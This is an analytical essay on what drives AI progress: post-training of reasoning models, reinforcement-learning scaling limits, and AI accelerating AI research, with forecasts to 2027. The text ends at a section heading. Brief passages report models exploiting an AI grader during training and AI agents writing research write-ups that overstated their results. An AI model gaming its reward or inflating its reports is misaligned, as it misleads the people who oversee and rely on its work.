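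The price rise is good evidence that a better successor doesn't make a chip worthless within two or three years. It is weaker evidence for a six-year life, because prices could fall quickly if the shortage ends. Wiblin notes that some AI chips are still running at full capacity after six to eight years, but those are the survivors of much smaller generations. Nvidia sold more than 60% of its H100s and the closely related H200s in 2024, so most of them won't be six years old until 2030.

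## Reasoning methods and post-training as causes

Growth in computing power did not speed up in 2024, but post-training changed greatly as developers began to train reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 is still more capable, so a larger training run can't explain the improvement.

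Timing alone doesn't show which part of post-training mattered. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, their models began to write out their reasoning, and each answer took more computation.

### How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the training in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company gave a pretrained model questions in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, along with its reasoning. DeepSeek graded only the final answers, not the reasoning, using a program that compared each answer with the known solution or ran the model's code against a set of tests.

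Next, the training algorithm made the text of above-average answers more probable and the text of below-average answers less probable. The model then moved on to new questions, and the cycle repeated. DeepSeek calls this method group relative policy optimization. The strength of each push depends on the answer's "advantage":

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes eight answers, two right ones that score 1 and six wrong ones that score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If the right answers happened to include a check of the arithmetic, the model becomes more likely to check its arithmetic without being instructed to.

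If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model can learn only from questions it gets right some of the time. A single right answer out of eight has an advantage of +2.65, so rare successes count heavily. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation, because it gives too much weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, but the model would then learn less from its few successes on hard questions.

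DeepSeek's model went through 10,400 rounds of this training and wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to review its work and try alternative approaches. *OR Else* (2026) mentions a later version of the method that corrects a bias towards longer answers, so some of the extra length may have been unnecessary.

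### Longer answers, tools and scaffolding

A model can also do better without further training by using more computation on each answer. It can reason for longer, or answer the same question many times and submit the most common result. Voting this way raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's trained model from 77.9% to 86.7%. Training is done once, but a vote among 16 answers takes about 16 times as much computation as a single answer every time someone asks a question.

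Other improvements come from what developers connect to the model. Tools such as a calculator or a web browser do jobs the model does badly. Scaffolding is software that organises the model's work, for example by dividing a task among several copies and storing their notes.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit for measuring post-training improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. It is an estimate of how many times as much training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the improvement. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test and 55% with a calculator. If it would need five times as much training compute to reach 55% without the calculator, the gain is fivefold.

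| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20-fold on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to work step by step | Over 9-fold on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding for a programming agent | Over 10-fold on one benchmark | None | About 80 times |
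| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26-fold on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10-fold on a range of tasks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

All these techniques existed before the first reasoning models, so post-training was already a source of progress before 2024. But the gains don't simply multiply, and many apply only to certain tasks. One combination of cleaner data and voting produced a gain of more than 2,000-fold on two maths benchmarks but only a little over sixfold on two science benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results, which often gave only a lower limit on the gain.

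### How much the first reasoning models gained

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) expressed the gain from reasoning methods as an equivalent increase in training computation. On difficult science questions, o1 performed as well as GPT-4o would have with about nine times as much training computation. Across several models and benchmarks, the central estimate was about tenfold, with a range from no gain to 100-fold. The reasoning models probably needed less than 20% more training computation.

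Two rough calculations suggest that the first reasoning models brought progress forward by somewhat less than a year. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as Thompson estimates, a tenfold gain equals about ten months of growth. The one-off jump of 4.7 points on the ECI equals about nine months of progress at the old rate of six points a year. The close agreement is partly luck, since a 100-fold gain would equal 21 months of growth.

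Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement in reasoning models came from training and how much from longer answers. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could run with or without extended reasoning, and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer answers. This assumes that the two models differed only in reasoning training. Even without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so the half credited to training includes some of the benefit of longer answers. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that longer answers contributed most of the improvement in the earliest reasoning models. The split is partly artificial because reinforcement learning made the extra length useful.

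A single jump of nine or ten months also can't explain why the frontier then kept rising at more than twice its old rate. To sustain that rate, something in post-training had to keep growing.

### Why the early gains were cheap

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computation used for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argued that developers could increase it this quickly only because they had started from almost nothing. The table shows his reasoning for a model whose pretraining takes 100 units of computation.

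| Reinforcement learning | Total training | Increase in total from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09-fold |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5-fold |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2-fold |

The first tenfold increase adds 9% to the cost of training, while the third makes training 5.5 times as expensive. DeepSeek's run was near the low end, at 3.75% of pretraining. But a chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row, and Ord thought the other leading developers were not far behind.

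Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reached a similar conclusion in 2025. If the computation used for reinforcement learning kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total training computation within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. If "every few months" means every four months, growth would slow from 1,000-fold to fourfold a year, about a fifth of the old rate on a logarithmic scale.

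In OpenAI's charts, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much computation when answering raised it from 20% to 80%. Ord concluded that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as tripling the length of answers. Ord also estimated that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

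These ratios are much less certain than the cost calculation. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its original charts, and most of the data come from one mathematics competition. Ord's comparison of o3 with GPT-5 fits the pattern only if GPT-5 received about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt gave some independent support, observing that large increases in reinforcement learning that year had brought somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps.

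Longer answers are an alternative to more reinforcement learning, but they add a cost every time the model is used. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on pretraining, $10 million on reinforcement learning and $2 billion a year on answering users. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would add a one-time cost of $90 million. By Ord's ratio, tripling the length of answers would bring the same improvement but add $4 billion a year. If reinforcement learning already cost $1 billion, a tenfold increase would add $9 billion, and both options would be expensive. Falling prices per token make longer answers more affordable, but a company can't make them another 30 times longer every year.

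### Flattening returns

Khatri and colleagues measured how returns to reinforcement learning change over a training run, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Their results fit an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers after training with computation C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and a B of 1, scores 40% at C_mid. Ten times as much computation raises its score to 56%, but another tenfold increase adds only about three points.

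Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the score at 100,000 hours. The curve had to flatten eventually because no score can exceed 100%. But the best method they compared had a ceiling of only 61%, so more training of the same kind would not have raised its score much further.

However, the ceiling applies only to one model, one method and one set of questions. Storing some numbers more precisely during training raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer answers also raised it, and a larger model surpassed a smaller one's final performance while using a sixth as much computation for reinforcement learning. A developer whose model stops improving can therefore make further gains by changing the method or using a larger model.

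It is also hard to tell in advance where the curve will flatten. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a line without a ceiling to two training runs, and over that range the fits were often almost indistinguishable. When they nearly doubled the computation, a model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the line, but the curve for one trained on mathematics and programming flattened. Both models were small, so this can't show where the largest ones stand.

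### New abilities or better choices?

The gain would be more clearly limited if reinforcement learning only taught a model to choose among approaches it had already learned in pretraining. Cheng and colleagues looked for evidence of this by comparing 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach missing from the original model's answers to the same question.

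Those approaches may not have been new. An approach that the original model used 2% of the time would appear in none of its 16 answers nearly three-quarters of the time. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave the models up to 1,024 attempts at each question. In mathematics, the trained model was usually better than the original on a single attempt but often solved fewer questions within 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle called BoxNet, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing approaches could produce either result.

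Much of the gain therefore probably comes from better selection among solutions the model could already produce after pretraining. That selection is still valuable, because a solution that a model finds once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to most people. Since the solutions come from pretraining, reinforcement learning may have more of them to select from each time pretraining improves.

### How the gains could continue

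One reply to the argument that the gain happened only once is that better training tasks could produce further gains. A model learns nothing from questions it always gets right, so a fixed set of questions becomes less useful as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues stopped repeating questions that their model answered correctly at least 90% of the time, which raised the ceiling on its performance. Developers can also build new training environments, such as a simulated office network that the model must repair, with automatic tests of the result. These could keep the model learning for longer, but each one takes effort to build and check.

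More efficient methods would also soften Ord's conclusion. Khatri and colleagues found that letting the model keep writing answers during training updates reduced processor idle time, so the model reached nearly the same ceiling sooner. But such gains would have to be very large to replace tenfold growth every few months.

Developers can also pass reasoning gains on to later models. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's reasoning, and Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3 had learned partly from an earlier version of R1. This saves developers from having to teach the same skills again. It helps weaker models catch up more than it advances the frontier, unless the new model starts its own reinforcement learning from a higher level and can learn from harder questions.

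### Why mathematics and code benefit most

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, and DeepSeek's run produced 5.3 million answers. A computer can check a number or run a test almost immediately, but people spending five minutes grading each answer would have needed about 220 years of full-time work. Some results also take a long time to arrive, as in Newsroom America's example of choosing a new research direction, where success may be hard to define and slow to confirm.

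An AI model can do the grading instead, but its mistakes become part of the training. Suppose the grader in the earlier example passes the two right answers and also two wrong ones that sound convincing. Four answers score 1 and four score 0, so every answer that passed has an advantage of +1, and the training rewards the convincing mistakes as much as the right answers. DeepSeek therefore did not use AI graders for reasoning questions. It used them for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training taught the model to exploit the grader.

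The measured gains mostly follow this pattern. Epoch AI found that only about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. The gains were very large on competition mathematics and very small on creative fiction and on guessing where someone took a photograph. But benchmarks mostly consist of questions with checkable answers, so this sample probably exaggerates how widely reasoning helps.

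Skills learned in mathematics don't reliably carry over to other work either. Cheng and colleagues trained two models from different families on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

By 2026, models' abilities differed greatly even between kinds of programming work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' time horizons are about 20 times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four. Reasoning models have so far remained stronger in mathematics and code than in other work, but this advantage may shrink because OpenAI has developed techniques for tasks that are harder to check, including the written proofs of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

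### A forecast of a slowdown

We can now begin to check a prediction based on the argument that easy growth would soon run out. In *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, the writer's best guess was that time horizons would grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of computing budgets. In one scenario, the doubling time would return to seven months by the end of 2026.

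Models would keep their earlier gains after such a slowdown. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about ten times as long as if they had doubled every seven months. If the doubling time then returned to seven months, models would stay two years ahead of the old trend.

Commenters on the essay saw a possible early sign of a slowdown. After o3, the horizon at 80% reliability seemed to return to its old growth rate, but the horizon at 50% reliability did not, and only a few models had come out since.

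Later evidence has mostly gone against the forecast. METR's doubling time was still 3.6 months in November 2026, and the ECI showed no slowdown in the ten months after GPT-5. METR estimated the recent speed-up at Anthropic at 1.3 to three times, and Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns there. The Redwood Research post's author had also expected 2026 to be slightly slower than 2025, but came to expect a faster year.

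The forecast could still prove right, since it also covers 2027. A recent slowdown would also be hard to see in an average. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for 28 months and then only once in the next seven months, the average doubling time would be only 3.9 months. The evidence for faster progress at Anthropic is also hard for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

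The forecast may also have been right about reinforcement learning but wrong about the overall pace. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which allowed more progress for the same research effort. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. If so, returns to reinforcement learning could already be shrinking while overall progress continues to speed up.

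## AI that speeds up AI research as a cause

AI that helps with AI research could keep progress accelerating in a way that extra chips or longer training runs can't. Researchers at a laboratory use a model they have trained to write code, run experiments and find faults in training. This helps them finish the next model sooner or make it better, and a better model helps them more with the one after that.

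Leading companies are trying to build AI that speeds up AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had an automated research "intern" by September, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

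Suppose a team spends two days writing the code for an experiment and three days waiting for the chips to run it. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, each experiment takes three and a half days instead of five, so the team completes experiments only 1.4 times as fast. The team could use the time saved to plan better experiments, which would raise the gain somewhat, but it would still need computation to find out which ideas work.

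A common formula for this is

pace of progress = U^a × C^(1 − a)

*U* is the uplift, the factor by which AI raises researchers' productivity. *C* is the factor by which computation for research has grown, and *a* sets how much labour matters compared with computation. A pace of 1 is the pace before AI helped.

Todd favours an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive by spring 2026, and reckons that this would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. If C is 1, then 1.6^a = 1.2, which gives a = 0.39. With this value of a, the fourfold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic also estimated that a fourfold increase would less than double the pace.

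*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a higher exponent, 0.55, also from Greenblatt, but applies it only to software progress, meaning better methods of building models. Overall progress also depends on computation for training, which faster researchers don't increase.

The two exponents are compatible. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, in line with Epoch AI's estimates, efficiency accounts for about 59% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. A fourfold uplift would make software progress 2.1 times as fast. Speeding up that 59% by a factor of 2.1 would make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, the same result as Todd's exponent gives.

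| Researcher uplift | Pace of software progress (a = 0.55) | Pace of overall progress (a = 0.39) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much uplift it would take to double overall progress. Software would have to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter about equally, so the uplift would have to be the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times.

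When a laboratory's researchers become more productive, it also has a reason to buy more computation for their experiments. If productivity and computation both double, software progress doubles, but doubling productivity alone would have raised it by a factor of only 1.46. Crediting AI with the whole doubling would therefore overstate its direct effect. Tadepalli argues that allowing for extra computation brings AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration below half, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%.

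### When the loop feeds itself

Each improvement in AI makes AI research faster, but it also uses up a relatively easy idea, so the next improvement takes more work. Successive improvements come more quickly if the speed of research grows by a larger factor than the work required, and more slowly if the work grows by a larger factor.

In this hypothetical example, the first improvement takes 12 months and each improvement doubles researchers' productivity. With a fixed amount of computation and an exponent of 0.55, each doubling makes research 1.46 times as fast. The table shows how long each improvement takes if the work required grows 1.2-fold or 1.8-fold each time.

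| Improvement | Work grows 1.2-fold each time | Work grows 1.8-fold each time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.9 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 8.1 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 6.7 months | 22.5 months |
| Fifth | 5.5 months | 27.7 months |

Researchers are 16 times as productive by the fifth improvement in both columns, but progress has sped up in one and slowed down in the other. Even strong evidence that AI makes researchers more productive is therefore not enough to show that each AI improvement makes the next one come faster. That also requires knowing how quickly ideas are getting harder to find, which outsiders can't observe directly.

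Growth in computation could keep AI progress fast for years, even if the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research fades and AI contributes little. Kwa, a researcher at METR, notes that computation has been tripling every year. If research effort scales with computation to the power of 0.45, this growth alone raises total effort about 1.6-fold a year.

A single jump in researchers' productivity speeds up progress only temporarily. If AI made every researcher three times as fast and then stopped improving, laboratories would work through the easy ideas sooner and progress would drift back towards its old rate. Cotra argues that at Anthropic, unless computation grows faster, the productivity gain from AI has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new speed. Cotra thinks the gain needed after several months of faster progress might be around tenfold, though the true figure could be much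 higher or lower.

### Researchers' estimates of their own speed

In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers completed tasks that METR had randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Kwa recounts that the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, when it had slowed them down by about 20% on average. They were working with models from early 2025, and Kwa attributes part of the error to inexperience with AI. The slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects researchers now, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

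Repeating the trial has become difficult. Developers preferred using AI so strongly that METR couldn't run a randomised comparison, and a trial limited to people who would still work without AI would probably miss those who gain most from it. In a later METR survey, engineers and researchers reported a roughly twofold uplift from AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone AI but varying the model. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

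Fable 5 came out about four months after Opus 4.6, so that is a large gain in a short time, and the gain over having no AI at all is probably larger. However, this was a pilot with one task, and a computer could measure the result immediately, which isn't true of work like deciding which experiment to run next month. Even if the same speed-up applied to everything a researcher does, Todd's exponent implies progress would be only about a quarter faster.

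Anthropic's surveys have produced much higher figures. In February 2026, the median estimate among its researchers was that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. A couple of months later, the average estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was a fourfold increase. By November, according to Cotra, staff informally reported about a twelvefold increase. That is close to the tenfold uplift that Cotra's argument requires, but the match could be chance, because the reported figure is unreliable and the required one is very uncertain.

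Todd discounts the fourfold figure because the survey was informal and attracted the heaviest users of AI. In another survey, one of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. METR criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

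The trend in these surveys may be more informative than the levels. Staff reported a fourfold uplift in the spring, while Greenblatt's figure was 1.6, which suggests that they exaggerated by a factor of 2.5. If they exaggerated by the same factor in November, the twelvefold uplift they reported then would mean a true uplift of 4.8, and progress would be about 1.8 times as fast as without AI. But the exaggeration may not have stayed the same, especially as more of the work became hard to imagine doing by hand.

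### Eight times as much code

Counting finished work avoids some of the problems with surveys. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's contributors each merged 2.5 times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2021–2024. The figure rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second.

Kwa infers from this that AI had more than doubled researchers' productivity. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, an eightfold rise in code multiplies their productivity by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

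Kwa shows that the uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as interpreting results. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend much less time coding and much more on other work, so coding must be about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. The uplift is then 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, they will spend nearly the whole day coding, so coding need only be about four times as fast, and the uplift is 3.07.

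The weaker part of the inference is the assumption that a line of code from 2026 is worth as much as one from 2023, because AI tends to write longer code. Developers in METR's 2025 trial added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per finished task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a real increase of about 4.4 times, and Kwa's uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 after an allowance for AI helping less with high-stakes code.

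Some of the extra code also has little value. People at METR now have AI build conveniences they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains after trimming is low-value code like this, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold and the uplift falls to 1.6, the same as Greenblatt's estimate.

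The figure could also be too low, because AI helps with more than code. If AI made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's 2.8 would become 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. With Todd's exponent, an uplift of 1.6 speeds up progress by about a fifth and one of 2.5 by about two-fifths, so even the higher uplift wouldn't have doubled Anthropic's pace by mid-2026.

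### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI reports that its median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August 2026, at the prices it charges customers. By October, the figure was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). That fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for each day of human work in August, and 5.7 in October.

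These figures measure how much researchers use AI. Success rates are a more useful measure of what they get from it, and those have risen more slowly. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the improvement could have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

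An agent that fails half the time can still save work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and a failed attempt is of no use. At a 23% success rate, delegating the task takes the researcher 2 hours 39 minutes on average, because they usually have to do it themselves anyway. At 46%, it takes 1 hour 57 minutes, which raises the speed-up from 1.1 times to 1.5 times. But if checking took an hour and a half, delegating would take slightly longer than doing the task by hand, even at 46%.

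OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. By that estimate, six people with agents would be worth ten without, so each person's work would count for about 1.7 times as much. This is still an opinion, but people may answer more carefully when asked how many colleagues they would give up than when asked how much faster they feel.

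The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI points out that its available computation had also grown greatly since 2025, so researchers might have run many of those experiments without agents. But agents have evidently removed some delays, because researchers now ask colleagues for less technical help, a change that more computation can't explain. Posts in one of the main support channels have declined, and a team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting.

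Planning has changed much less. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced in August, and researchers in OpenAI's interviews still complained about agents' judgement. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, though someone still had to choose the task. The figure depends partly on Claude's own ratings.

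### Can AI do the research itself?

As AI takes over more of the coding, the work left to humans limits progress more. The speed-up can therefore keep growing only if AI can also choose good questions, invent methods and recognise when an idea has failed.

Many tests avoid this difficulty by asking agents to improve a measurement, such as the speed of a training run. METR (2026) warns that an agent might do well on such textbook problems but fail to improve the highly optimised methods of a leading laboratory. Most of these tests also have no human result for comparison, or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work.

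The AI company Prime Intellect ran a test of this kind that has a human record. Agents had to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible, which people had already reduced from 3,290 to 2,600. Prime Intellect cut off the agents' internet access because agents in earlier experiments seemed to rely too much on other people's solutions. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models. But no agent found a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked all resembled ones already in the research literature.

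Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested invention more directly. They asked models to devise a training method as good as a recently published one the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, even though they used thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The models' write-ups overstated the results.

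This was a demanding test, because published methods are the ideas that worked. Most human researchers given the same problem might also have failed to match the published method. The test also covers only one invention, so the gap between 15% and 2% is weak evidence of which model is the better researcher. The inflated write-ups are a more practical concern, because a laboratory that runs thousands of AI experiments needs someone to find the few real improvements, and misleading reports slow that search.

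Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but here, as in the other tests, agents were much better at carrying out research than at directing it.

AI may already be starting to contribute research ideas. OpenAI's interviewees said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage over AI in ideas. If AI is contributing in this way, tests of models from the summer of 2026 would soon understate what laboratories can do with newer models.

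### The forecast of an automated researcher in 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

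The forecast rests mainly on METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 at less than 4%. They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

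| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent. They rely heavily on figures from one company, some of them self-reported, so an error in those figures would shift several dates at once. Lifland and colleagues also couldn't firmly establish why their earlier model was wrong, so it is hard to know how far to trust the adjusted one. But most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, and their dates could be too late if better AI is speeding up AI research.

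Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data on work inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from ECI scores, Naam puts the frontier time horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours for an 80% success rate. In real work, OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9 minutes. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 177 times as long as Google's. The ratios of 33 and 41 mentioned earlier compare the same models on both measures. The original *AI 2027* scenario, an earlier forecast from the AI Futures Project, implied tasks more than 110 times as long as those in either company's data.

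Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can reliably do unattended. It is weaker evidence that AI isn't speeding up research. OpenAI's success rates suggest that an agent that is 80% reliable only on 12-minute jobs may still save time on a three-hour one if a researcher can check the result quickly. Some internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But full automation would leave no human researchers to catch the failures, so low reliability is a much bigger problem for that forecast than for the claim of a modest speed-up.

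The two sides also rely on data from different companies. The forecast uses mostly Anthropic's figures, while Naam uses hardly any because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. Anthropic could be ahead, or its surveys and internal scores could make its progress look faster than OpenAI's would on the same measures. If Anthropic published success rates for real tasks by length, as OpenAI has, outsiders could begin to tell which explanation is right.

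Even AI that matches human researchers might not speed up progress dramatically. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey from August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that a two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Eight experts in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20%, and ten forecasters with strong records on other subjects gave 8%. When they assumed that AI would outperform people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the figures were 20.5% and 18%.

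The groups were small, and they answered before any of the 2026 evidence was available. The experts gave a threefold acceleration better than even odds only on the assumption that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to reach about that level in 2027, but it was still well short of it in the tests by Owen and Bye and by Kirgis and colleagues.

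## Telling a lasting acceleration from a burst

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the amount of computation in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or 11.5-fold growth a year. That pace didn't last. Epoch AI estimates that computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. From the same starting point, five years at the earlier rate would lead to about 65 times as much computation as five years at the later one. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's list also included game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero, but the choice of models alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

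The early growth came mostly from researchers paying to run more chips at once. A team can go from 10 chips to 100 within months and for little money, but going from 100,000 to a million takes years of construction and many billions of dollars. The growth up to 2018 was therefore a burst, because multiplying the number of chips became harder as the training runs grew. Readers could not have seen this from the growth curve alone, which was still exponential when OpenAI published it.

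### Setting the test in advance

Anyone who wants to test whether a speed-up will last should decide before the next results come in how to measure capability, which earlier period to use for the old rate, and what score each explanation predicts by a given date. Otherwise they can easily find a measure or a starting date that gives the answer they expect.

The choice of measure can determine how much progress an analyst finds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. At 14 points a year, that gain equals more than a year and a half of progress, but an analyst who followed only pretraining loss would have seen almost none.

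In 2026 the opposite happened. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by 0.156 a year since February, 7.1 times as fast as the 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Neither the ECI nor the MCI, an index METR calculates, shows such a break. To explain the gap, METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use longer answers, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that this is only a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed research note. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could find an acceleration in both periods or in neither.

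### A jump and a doubled rate

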